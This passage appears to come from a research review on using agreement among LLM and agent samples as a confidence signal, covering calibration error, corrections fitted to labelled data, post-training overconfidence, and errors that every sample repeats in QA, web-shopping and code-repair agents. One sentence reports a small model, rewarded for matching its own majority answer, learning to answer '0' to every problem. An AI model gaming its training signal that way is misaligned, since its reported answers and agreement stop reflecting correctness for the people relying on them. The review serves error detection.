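Measuring agreement takes several samples or several runs. Taking ten samples per step raised token use almost tenfold on WebArena-Lite. For whole runs, Mehta used at least three, Li and colleagues eight, and Ma and colleagues ten. Three runs of a HotpotQA question cost Mehta about $0.03 to $0.15, a small sum but three times the cost of one run. Bouchard and Chauhan paid about $0.002 per task for a model to judge whether runs had reached the same outcome, so nearly all of the added cost came from the extra runs.

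Extra runs also make agreement more informative. In Bouchard and Chauhan's customer-service tasks, the average AUROC of that judged agreement rose from 0.63 with one extra run to 0.68 with three. Several of their agreement measures were still improving at three extra runs, so their comparison may understate how well agreement would perform with more runs.

They recommend using stated confidence by default, because it needs only one run, and using agreement when someone is already running the agent several times or when the stakes justify the extra runs. Stated confidence has a further advantage when an agent can make purchases or change records, because nothing has to be reset for another run.

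### Using both signals

Mehta combined agreement and stated confidence in a logistic regression, which learns how much weight to give each signal. The combination did no better than agreement alone, with an AUROC of 0.646 for Claude, 0.727 for GPT-5 and 0.701 for Llama, compared with 0.651, 0.734 and 0.739. Stated confidence probably had little information to add, because on its own it was barely better than guessing. Fitting a useless extra variable to 100 questions would be expected to lower the scores slightly. Mehta suggests instead that agreement already contains the predictive information in stated confidence, but the two signals were almost uncorrelated.

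Ou and colleagues got more encouraging results by weighting each vote by its stated confidence. This raised accuracy over a plain vote by 4.7, 2.8 and 2.0 percentage points in three cases and made no difference in the fourth. In a simple version of such a vote, two runs that gave one answer with a confidence of 95 each would outweigh three that gave another with a confidence of 60 each, by 190 to 180. These results show that stated confidence can help choose between answers when runs disagree, but not that combining it with agreement predicts failure better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) averaged the rankings from several signals on exam questions, but its sample was too small to show a clear benefit.

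Nobody has yet combined agreement and stated confidence to predict failure on agent tasks where both work well, although Li and colleagues' runs would allow it. The gain could be substantial if the two signals make different mistakes. For example, if each has an AUROC of 0.80, both are normally distributed with the same spread for successes and failures, and they are independent given the outcome, their sum would have an AUROC of 0.88. The gain would be smaller if both mostly reflect how hard the question is.

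## Can the share of agreeing samples be read as a probability of being right?

The share of agreeing samples is usually not a reliable probability of being right, even when it ranks answers well. In tests, it differed from the true success rate by 4 to 41 percentage points on average, and the larger errors were mostly overestimates. The share can be corrected using cases with known outcomes, but a correction fitted to one agent may not work for another.

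### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *N* cases into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases *n*ₘ:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks ten times, and we measure its confidence on each task as the share of runs that give the most common answer.

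| Bin | Tasks | Average agreement | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Medium agreement | 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Low agreement | 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115, so agreement differs from the true accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. The ECE ignores the direction of the error, so it doesn't show that agreement is too high in two bins and too low in the third.

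Small samples also inflate the ECE. With ten bins of ten tasks each, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.10 even if every bin had a score of 0.8 and a true success probability of 0.8.

### Agreement on exam questions

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested agreement as a confidence score. In a graduate computer science course, 53 people drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, 265,000 in total. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

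The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations of test condition and benchmark, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls these correlations weak, but a finely graded score can't have a rank correlation of 1 with a yes-or-no outcome. Ignoring ties, the lowest and highest values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.87, so agreement ranked answers well in the best case.

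Calibration was much worse. The table gives results for GPQA, where an entry is one person's 50 samples on one question.

| Model | Average agreement | Majority right | ECE | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
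| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

In every row, the ECE is almost exactly the average agreement minus the accuracy. This happens when agreement exceeds accuracy in nearly every bin, so these models were consistently overconfident. GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than mini's on the same questions, but its answers were slightly less accurate.

The 48% may be somewhat too high, because Ding counted unreadable answers as wrong and a few questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. Nobody recorded which model versions the participants used, so Ding repeated part of the test on 48 questions with the April 2025 versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than mini (0.89 against 0.82) but no more accurate.

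These models are no longer current, but Ding also ran a small test of newer ones, with ten samples on each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong. The pattern may persist in later models, though 48 questions are too few to compare the two models precisely.

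### The floor under agreement

The number of possible answers also affects what a given share means. On GPQA, which has four options, the most popular one gets at least a quarter of the votes. If a model guessed at random, its top option would average about 32% of the votes with 50 samples and about 50% with five. It would be right only 25% of the time in both cases. On AIME, random guesses would spread over a thousand numbers and hardly ever match. Agreement of 40% is therefore close to what guessing produces on GPQA with a small sample, but on AIME it shows a clear preference for one answer.

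This floor explains why low agreement on GPQA overstates the chance of being right. It can't explain why answers with more than 80% agreement were so often wrong, because random guesses rarely agree that much across 50 samples.

### Stated confidence and P(True)

Ding also compared agreement with stated confidence and P(True) on 50 GPQA questions, using GPT-4.1 mini.

| Signal | Rank correlation with a correct majority | ECE |
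|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average of the three rankings | 0.30 | 0.13 |

With so few questions, the differences in correlation could easily be due to chance. The software could also read the stated confidence on only 39 of the 50 questions, and on AIME it could read only three.

The combined ranking probably has a low ECE because its average confidence happens to match the model's accuracy, not because it contains more information. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average 0.5, and GPT-4.1 mini was right on about half of GPQA. On an easier set of questions, the same method would be underconfident.

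### Does training after the first stage cause overconfidence?

Ding suggests that post-training makes a model repeat one answer more often without making that answer more likely to be right, but does not test this. Post-training starts from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then fine-tune it on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), train it to favour responses that people or other models prefer, or reward it for correct answers.

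Training a model to predict text should affect agreement differently from rewarding it for correct answers. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell which is right on a given question. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 0.6, so agreement matches accuracy. If training rewards correct answers instead, sampling in those proportions is rewarded 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while always answering A is rewarded 60% of the time. Training then pushes agreement from 0.6 toward 1, but the accuracy of the majority vote stays at 60% because A was already the majority answer.

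The most direct evidence comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped answers by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Across more than 650 combinations of model, question set and response style, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences.

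Base models were also miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering school mathematics problems. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest share of the votes. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that pretraining should calibrate a model's answers only if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. An agent that reasons before each action often can't make that prediction, so its vote shares might be miscalibrated even without reward training.

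*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed one model family, Tülu 3, through each stage of training. The researchers asked 22,267 factual questions and called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
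| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common, but confident right answers also became more common, by a factor of nearly four. Token probability doesn't measure agreement between samples, so Huang and colleagues also drew ten more samples for the confident errors of their post-trained models. In 68% of cases the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

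The accuracy results are less reliable. One table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while another shows it rising on both question sets. The increase in confident errors is therefore better supported than any claim about how accuracy changed.

Two other papers report that post-training improved accuracy but made calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while expected calibration error rose by 13.1. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct answers raised its average confidence on AIME from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

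But some of the added agreement reflects real improvement. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how similar in meaning 16 outputs were at each stage of training for the Olmo 3 models. The fully trained reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity. On GSM8K, it got 93% of attempts right, compared with 56% for the base model, so many of the lost outputs must have been wrong answers. On instruction-following tasks, however, 83% of the diversity loss remained when they compared only correct outputs.

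The loss of diversity also depended on the type of training. In the reasoning model, almost all of it came from supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two other models. Models that went straight from the base stage to reward training kept 93% of their diversity on average. That seems to conflict with the idea that rewards are the main cause, although similarity between texts is only a rough guide to whether their answers agree.

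Post-training is a likely cause of Ding's results, but no single stage of it is always responsible. Confirming this cause for GPT-4.1 would require its base model, which OpenAI has not released.

Training a model by rewarding agreement itself is especially harmful. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a model using its own majority answer as the correct one. The majority's share rose faster than it did in training with the true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. In an extreme case from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way learned to answer "0" to every science problem, so its samples always agreed.

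### Fitting a correction to labelled cases

With labelled cases, one can replace each agreement score with the accuracy observed at that score. In the three-bin example, 0.95 would become 0.80, 0.70 would become 0.60, and 0.40 would become 0.45.

*Isotonic regression* does this without fixed bins. It assumes that accuracy never falls as the score rises, and it merges neighbouring scores where accuracy does fall in the data. For example, if 20 tasks with 70% agreement are right 60% of the time and 20 tasks with 80% agreement are right 50% of the time, all 40 get a probability of 0.55.

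Such a map can correct the probabilities, but it can't improve the ranking. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, it would turn agreement of 80% or more into a probability of about 0.52. That probability is accurate but of little use, since the model was right on 48% of all entries.

*Split-conformal* methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold instead. Suppose we collect 99 tasks that an agent got wrong and set the threshold at the 90th lowest agreement score. If new tasks come from the same source, the next wrong answer's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it will exceed the threshold at most 10% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores.

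The guarantee limits how many wrong answers are accepted, not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. It can also be impossible to use when wrong answers have high agreement. Ding's figures imply that about 71% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers on GPQA had at least 80% agreement. If more than a tenth of an agent's wrong answers are unanimous, the threshold in this example is full agreement. No score can exceed that, so the agent would never answer.

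Mehta compared a threshold calibrated on 70% of tasks with a rule that requires several runs to be unanimous. The two gave similar accuracy for the same share of questions answered, and Mehta concludes that agreement is well calibrated without labelled data. But both methods rank tasks by agreement, so we should expect similar results. With three runs, unanimous answers were right 88% of the time for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and someone without labels wouldn't know these accuracies.

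### Learning from agreement without labels

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, propose a correction that needs no correct answers. The method, BASC, works as follows:

1. It samples two answers to each of several hundred questions and records whether they match.
2. It gives the first answer a score, such as the average probability of its tokens.
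3. It uses isotonic regression to learn how often the two answers match at each score.
4. For a new question, it samples one answer and reports the matching rate for that answer's score.

A single pair of samples either matches or doesn't, so we learn little about a question from it. But if 70 of 100 pairs with similar scores match, average agreement around that score is about 0.7. BASC can therefore estimate agreement without sampling any one question many times. Another version of BASC learns its own score from the model's internal state.

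Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and question answering. The ECE columns show the two kinds of task separately, and the AUROC is averaged over all tasks.

| Confidence score | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.635 |
| BASC with token probability | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.647 |
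| BASC with a learned score | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.836 |
| Learned from correct answers | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.732 |

On mathematics, agreement among 100 samples was about as well calibrated as a score learned from correct answers, but on question answering its calibration error was more than twice as large. BASC, which is trained to predict this agreement, had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on question answering than the agreement itself. This is probably because BASC gives many questions similar scores, so its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Its AUROC was much lower, which means it was worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

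BASC learns to predict agreement, so it inherits any gap between agreement and truth. If *C* is the confidence it reports and *S* is the true rate of agreement, then

|P(right | *C*) − *C*| ≤ |E[*S* | *C*] − *C*| + |P(right | *C*) − E[*S* | *C*]|.

More unlabelled questions shrink the error in predicting agreement (the first term on the right) but not the gap between agreement and accuracy (the second). Two GPT-4.1 answers to the same GPQA question would match about 80% of the time, so BASC would learn to output probabilities around 0.8 for answers that are right about half the time.

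More samples don't close that gap either. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine agreement with the model's stated confidence in competing answers. In one of their examples, a model is 60% confident that a person was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that the year was 1990. Since only one can be true, their method divides each figure by the total, 120%, to get 50%, and then averages this with the share of samples that give the answer. On short factual questions, the method was better calibrated with ten model calls than agreement alone was with 100. It still relies on the model finding the alternatives plausible, so it wouldn't correct an error if the model is confident in it and rejects every alternative.

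### Calibration of whole agent runs

For agents answering HotpotQA questions, Mehta found an ECE of 0.090 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.148 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.153 for GPT-5 and 0.172 for Gemini 3 Pro. These errors are much smaller than GPT-4.1's on GPQA. Mehta tested each model on 100 questions, so chance accounts for part of each error, and the differences among the three higher values mean little.

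The result also depends heavily on how answers are scored. Claude was scored as right 81.5% of the time when Mehta accepted an answer that contained the reference or was contained in it, but only 43.6% of the time when Mehta required an exact match. Its runs agreed just as much in both cases. WebArena's automatic checks miss many successes, so a correction fitted to their results would predict the chance of passing the check, which can be well below the chance of having done the task.

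A correction fitted to one agent can fail on another. When at least 80% of samples agreed on a GPQA answer, that answer was right 72% of the time for GPT-4.1 mini reasoning step by step, but 52% of the time for GPT-4.1. Using the first model's correction for the second would overstate its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

Changing the temperature also changes agreement. If a model chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, it chooses the first with a probability of 0.84 at temperature 0.5, although that action is no more likely to be right. In Mehta's test on 20 questions, Gemini averaged 1.0 distinct action sequences at temperature zero and 2.2 at 0.7, with 75% accuracy at both. A correction fitted at 0.7 and applied at temperature zero would treat every question as easy.

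The relationship between agreement and accuracy can also change with a new website or type of task. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On medical questions, the predictions rose roughly in line with how consistent the models' answers were. On mathematics problems, predictions and consistency had a U-shaped relationship, which suggests that the models answered consistently both when they were nearly always right and when they were nearly always wrong. A correction that rises steadily with agreement cannot separate those two cases.

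A correction fitted on one set of tasks can make the probabilities less accurate on another, even when the tasks differ only modestly. When Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC to token probabilities on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, the ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected probabilities. The version with a learned score did better, at 0.095. The safest course is to label some tasks from each new setting. About 60 tasks with high agreement are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within ten percentage points.

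### From steps to a whole task

The share of samples that agree on a single step is even further from the probability of finishing the task. On WebArena-Lite, the most popular action received 76.2% of the votes on average. Multiplying that share together over ten steps gives a 7% chance of success, but Lee and colleagues' agent completed 43% of its tasks. The product is too low partly because a step can have several acceptable actions and because an agent can recover from some mistakes.

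The product of the steps' agreement shares can also be too high. If an agent misreads the task at the start and 95% of its samples then agree on each action, the product over ten steps is about 60%, although the run is almost certain to fail. Correcting each step's share separately wouldn't solve this, because one early error can make many later steps fail together.

Computing one score for the whole run, such as its average vote margin, and fitting a model that estimates the probability of success from that score makes more sense. The fit accounts for harmless disagreement, recovery and linked errors, at least on average. Lee and colleagues' recorded votes and outcomes would be enough to try this on WebArena-Lite, with some tasks held back to check the probabilities.

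## When do samples agree on a wrong answer, and what can reveal it?

Unanimous wrong answers occur in factual questions, web shopping and software repair, and drawing more samples from the same model rarely exposes them. A second model's answers can often expose them, but they also differ from some right answers and sometimes contain the same mistake. Tests can also expose wrong answers if they don't depend on the agent's interpretation of the task. Telling a coding agent to explain its plan or write a test before editing didn't make it more successful.

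### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that samples agree on, using short factual questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They took a model's greedy answer to each question and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and *inconsistent* otherwise.

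Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. If a small model makes 400 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a large one makes 100 of each, the self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%. The two models may make their 100 self-consistent errors on different questions, since the larger model may correct some of the smaller model's errors and repeat others more consistently.

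Tan and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the average AUROC for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both question sets.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.75 | 0.89 |
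| Probe with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict its errors. Each probe in the table was trained on one question set and tested on the other.

Across individual cases, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. Part of this gap comes from how the errors were selected. An error counted as self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all matched, and semantic entropy was then computed from ten new samples at the same temperature. Those ten will nearly always match too, so self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, and hardly any correct answer can score lower. If every self-consistent error and 90% of correct answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because ties count half and the other 10% of correct answers have higher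 entropy than the errors. Selection also inflates the AUROC on inconsistent errors, which had to show some disagreement to be included.

A user who doesn't know which kind of error a model has made would see an AUROC between those for the two kinds. Based on the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.80 if a fifth of errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

The results for P(True) and the probe are better evidence that these errors are hard to detect, because neither method was used to select the errors. Both did worse on self-consistent errors, by 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. Unanimous errors therefore resemble correct answers in other ways besides their vote counts.

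### Agents that fail on every run

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) looked for similar failures in agents that repair software. Four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each, at temperature 0.5. In each task, the agent received a bug report and a copy of a Python project, and could submit a *patch* (a set of edits to the code). The project's tests then determined whether the patch worked.

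| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column *silent semantic failures*, because someone who only saw that the agent had submitted a patch would notice nothing wrong. They are concentrated in some of the tasks. GPT-5 failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks. If it had a 44% chance of success on every task, it would be expected to fail all five on only about three.

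The counts also depend on how often a model submits a patch. GPT-5 submitted one in every run, so its 19 tasks are the ones it never solved. Gemini's count is low partly because many of its failed runs submitted nothing. On one task, it used all 250 allowed steps in each run, repeating the same searches through the code without editing anything. Mehta describes this as honest failure. It is at least visible, but the agent ran out of steps rather than choosing to abstain.

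An agent that submits a patch in all five runs of a task could still fail with five unrelated fixes, and comparing the patches would then reveal disagreement. To rule this out, Mehta measured how much text the patches from different runs had in common.

| Model | Same task, silent failures | Same task, all tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
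| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Mehta compares the first column with the last and concludes that the agents rebuild the same wrong fix each time. But patches for different tasks are a weak baseline, because they usually edit different files, often in different projects, and so share almost no text. Two patches for the same bug tend to edit the same function, so they will overlap even if they take different approaches.

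The middle column is a fairer baseline if it uses the same similarity measure. For three of the four models, patches for silently failed tasks were slightly less alike than patches in general, while Claude's were more alike. The figures therefore don't show that agents repeat wrong fixes more closely than right ones. Agents could still be repeating the same wrong idea in different code, which a text comparison would miss. Grouping each task's five patches by what they do would show whether this happens.

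Agents that answer questions or shop online also fail consistently. In Mehta's HotpotQA study, agents were consistently wrong on 5.5% to 10% of questions, meaning that their ten runs followed at most two action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. These questions accounted for 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong majority answers but only 25% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama made more errors (44 on 200 questions, compared with Claude's 33), but its runs visibly disagreed on more of them.

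Some of these consistent errors were scoring mistakes. An annotator judged that about 30% of the 52 cases on the hardest questions gave the right answer in different words. Excluding these correct answers from the 67 total cases would lower the average rate across the four models from 8.4% to about 6.4%.

On WebShop, Ma and colleagues found that all ten runs failed on some tasks with high GraphACM scores, which measure agreement at matched states. They don't say how many tasks. Success required the maximum reward, so an agent that bought nearly the right product still failed. For example, an agent might find a good match in every run but always buy it without selecting the requested size, though the study did not trace the causes.

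### Where the shared mistake comes from

A model can misread the instruction in the same way every time. The best-documented case in Mehta's coding study concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, Astropy silently converted it to another type, and the correct patch removed that conversion. Claude treated the task as adding a warning and leaving the behaviour unchanged. It worked on the warning for 30 to 50 steps in each of its five runs, and all five failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake but took only seven steps.

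An early wrong action may also cause samples to agree on a wrong answer. Mehta blames such actions for the small gains from voting on HotpotQA. But several whole runs will agree on the error only if each takes the same wrong action. If an agent takes it 60% of the time, five independent runs will all take it only about 8% of the time. Step-level samples are more vulnerable, because all those drawn after the wrong action have it in their history.

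*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem within a single response, called *committed failure*, in which a model settles early on a wrong line of reasoning. Past a certain point, using uncertainty from further tokens makes the failure harder to detect.

Reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The weights are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics and science problems eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated *C*, the fraction of pairs of wrong samples that had the same answer. For example, if four wrong samples answer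 12 and two answer 15, 7 of the 15 pairs match, so *C* is 0.47.

Reasoning raised *C* in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, by a median of 0.13. On GPQA, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model, while random choices among the three wrong options would give 0.33. Reasoning also reduced errors, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. But when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples, *C* was still higher with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough such problems.

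Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. As with larger models in Tan and colleagues' study, errors were fewer but harder to detect by counting votes. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.87 without reasoning to 0.81 with it for the smaller model, and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. The evidence comes from one model family and doesn't include agents.

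Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors could come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by supervised training, but they did not test either explanation.

In a long input, the position of the relevant information can make most samples wrong at once. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, gave models a question and up to 30 documents and asked which document contained the answer. When the right document was the last of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. This result alone doesn't show agreement, because the eight samples could each have named a different wrong document. But in one example, seven of the eight relied on the first document when the answer was in the last.

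Byerly and Khashabi also placed the question before the documents, after them, or in both places. The format changed accuracy by up to 20%, but in every format accuracy fell sharply when the right document came late in a long input. Newer models may handle long inputs better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A web agent often receives a page as a long list of elements, so all its samples could overlook the same button near the end. Reordering the list and sampling again could test this.

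### Do other models make the same mistake?

If a second model doesn't share the error, comparing the two models' answers will expose it. Published estimates of how often models share errors range from 10% to 71%, largely because the studies measure different things.

| Study | Cases counted | What counts as sharing | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B makes a self-consistent error | Llama 3.1 70B consistently makes the same error | 9.6% |
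| Kim and colleagues, Helm | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models are wrong | Same wrong option | 42% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 and a Claude model are both wrong | Same wrong option | 50–71% |
| Mehta, coding | GPT-5 or Llama 4 fails silently | Both fail silently | 49% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) contains the two largest comparisons. Both use models' answers to multiple-choice questions from public leaderboards, one with 71 models on Helm and the other with 349 on Hugging Face.

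Much of the difference between 9.6% and 60% can come from which cases are counted. Suppose model A makes 100 self-consistent errors, and model B answers 60 of those questions correctly. B gives the same wrong answer as A on 24 of the other 40, but repeats it in every sample on only 10. If we count only the questions both models got wrong, they share 24 of 40 errors, or 60%. They share 10 of 100, or 10%, under Tan and colleagues' definition.

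Multiple-choice questions also make it easier for errors to match. Random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time on Helm and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options. Unrelated models may agree more often than that without having learned the same misconception, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Their regression for Helm implies that two models, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would choose the same option about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Errors in the answer key could contribute to this pattern. If the key is wrong and two accurate models agree on the right answer, the analysis will record a shared error.

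In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them (71%). Ding expected them to match on 38%, given how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which was not statistically significant.

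These figures also give a rough estimate of how useful a second model would be. GPT-4.1 got about 24 of the 46 questions wrong. The models' accuracies imply that disagreement with Opus would flag about 18 of those errors, but also about seven of GPT-4.1's 22 right answers. Disagreement with Sonnet would flag about 14 errors and three right answers. A second model can reveal many errors that the first repeats, but someone still has to decide which model is right.

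In Mehta's coding study, GPT-5 failed silently on 19 of the 50 tasks and Llama 4 on 33. The 49% overlap is the number of tasks on which both failed silently, 17, divided by the number on which at least one did. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13 tasks, and would produce 17 or more less than 1% of the time, so the two models do tend to fail silently on the same tasks. That could be because some tasks are hard for both, and the study did not check whether the models submitted similar patches.

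On eight of the 50 tasks, every model failed in every run. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so all eight are among its 19 silent failures. On the other 11, some other model succeeded at least once, so comparing its patches with GPT-5's might have shown that something was wrong. Tests can also cause shared failures, since every model may fail a test that requires behaviour the bug report never mentions.

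### Reading a second model's activations

Instead of comparing two models' answers, Tan and colleagues passed the first model's answer to a second model and read the second model's internal activations. A probe on each model estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong, and the combined score is

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe.

They chose the weight λ on separate validation questions. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, the largest improvement among the methods tested.

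Much of the gain may come from using a larger model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B had 0.874, and the two combined had 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight on its probe (λ) was 1, so the smaller model's probe contributed nothing. But size doesn't explain all of the gain, because adding a probe on Llama 3.2 3B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, even though that probe alone had 0.813.

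A simpler baseline would be to ask the larger model the question and check whether its answer matches. If that works equally well, training a probe is unnecessary. The probe also requires questions with known answers and access to the second model's activations, which most commercial providers don't offer. Tan and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe for each kind of error, but a detector in use would face both kinds.

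Asking a second model to judge the answer is easier, but the judge can share the error. Kim and colleagues used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models, and each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared errors as correct. The bias was larger when the judge and the graded model came from the same company or family.

### Asking the same model differently

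Sampling again with a new prompt is cheaper than using a second model. Participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, so GPT-4.1 often received the same question in several wordings. Ding called an answer confidently wrong if at least 80% of samples agreed and at most 30% were right. At least one participant got a confidently wrong answer on 50% of GPQA questions, and every participant who tried the question got one on 28%, so more than half of these errors appeared for everyone who asked. Errors probably persist across wordings less often than this suggests, because an average of only 2.5 participants tried each question, and when only one did, that participant's error counts as appearing for everyone.

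Ding also shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, to check whether the models were agreeing on an answer or on a position in the list. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer in the original order and both shuffled orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, wherever the right answer was. Much of their agreement must therefore have depended on option order.

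Shuffling lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, but it is unclear why. The original questions had twelve right answers in each position, so a preference for certain positions should not lower average accuracy when the order is random. Some of the drop could be chance, since there were only 48 questions, and the models may also have seen the questions in their original order during training. Ding did not report whether answers that stayed the same after shuffling were more often right, which we would need to know to use shuffling as a test for errors.

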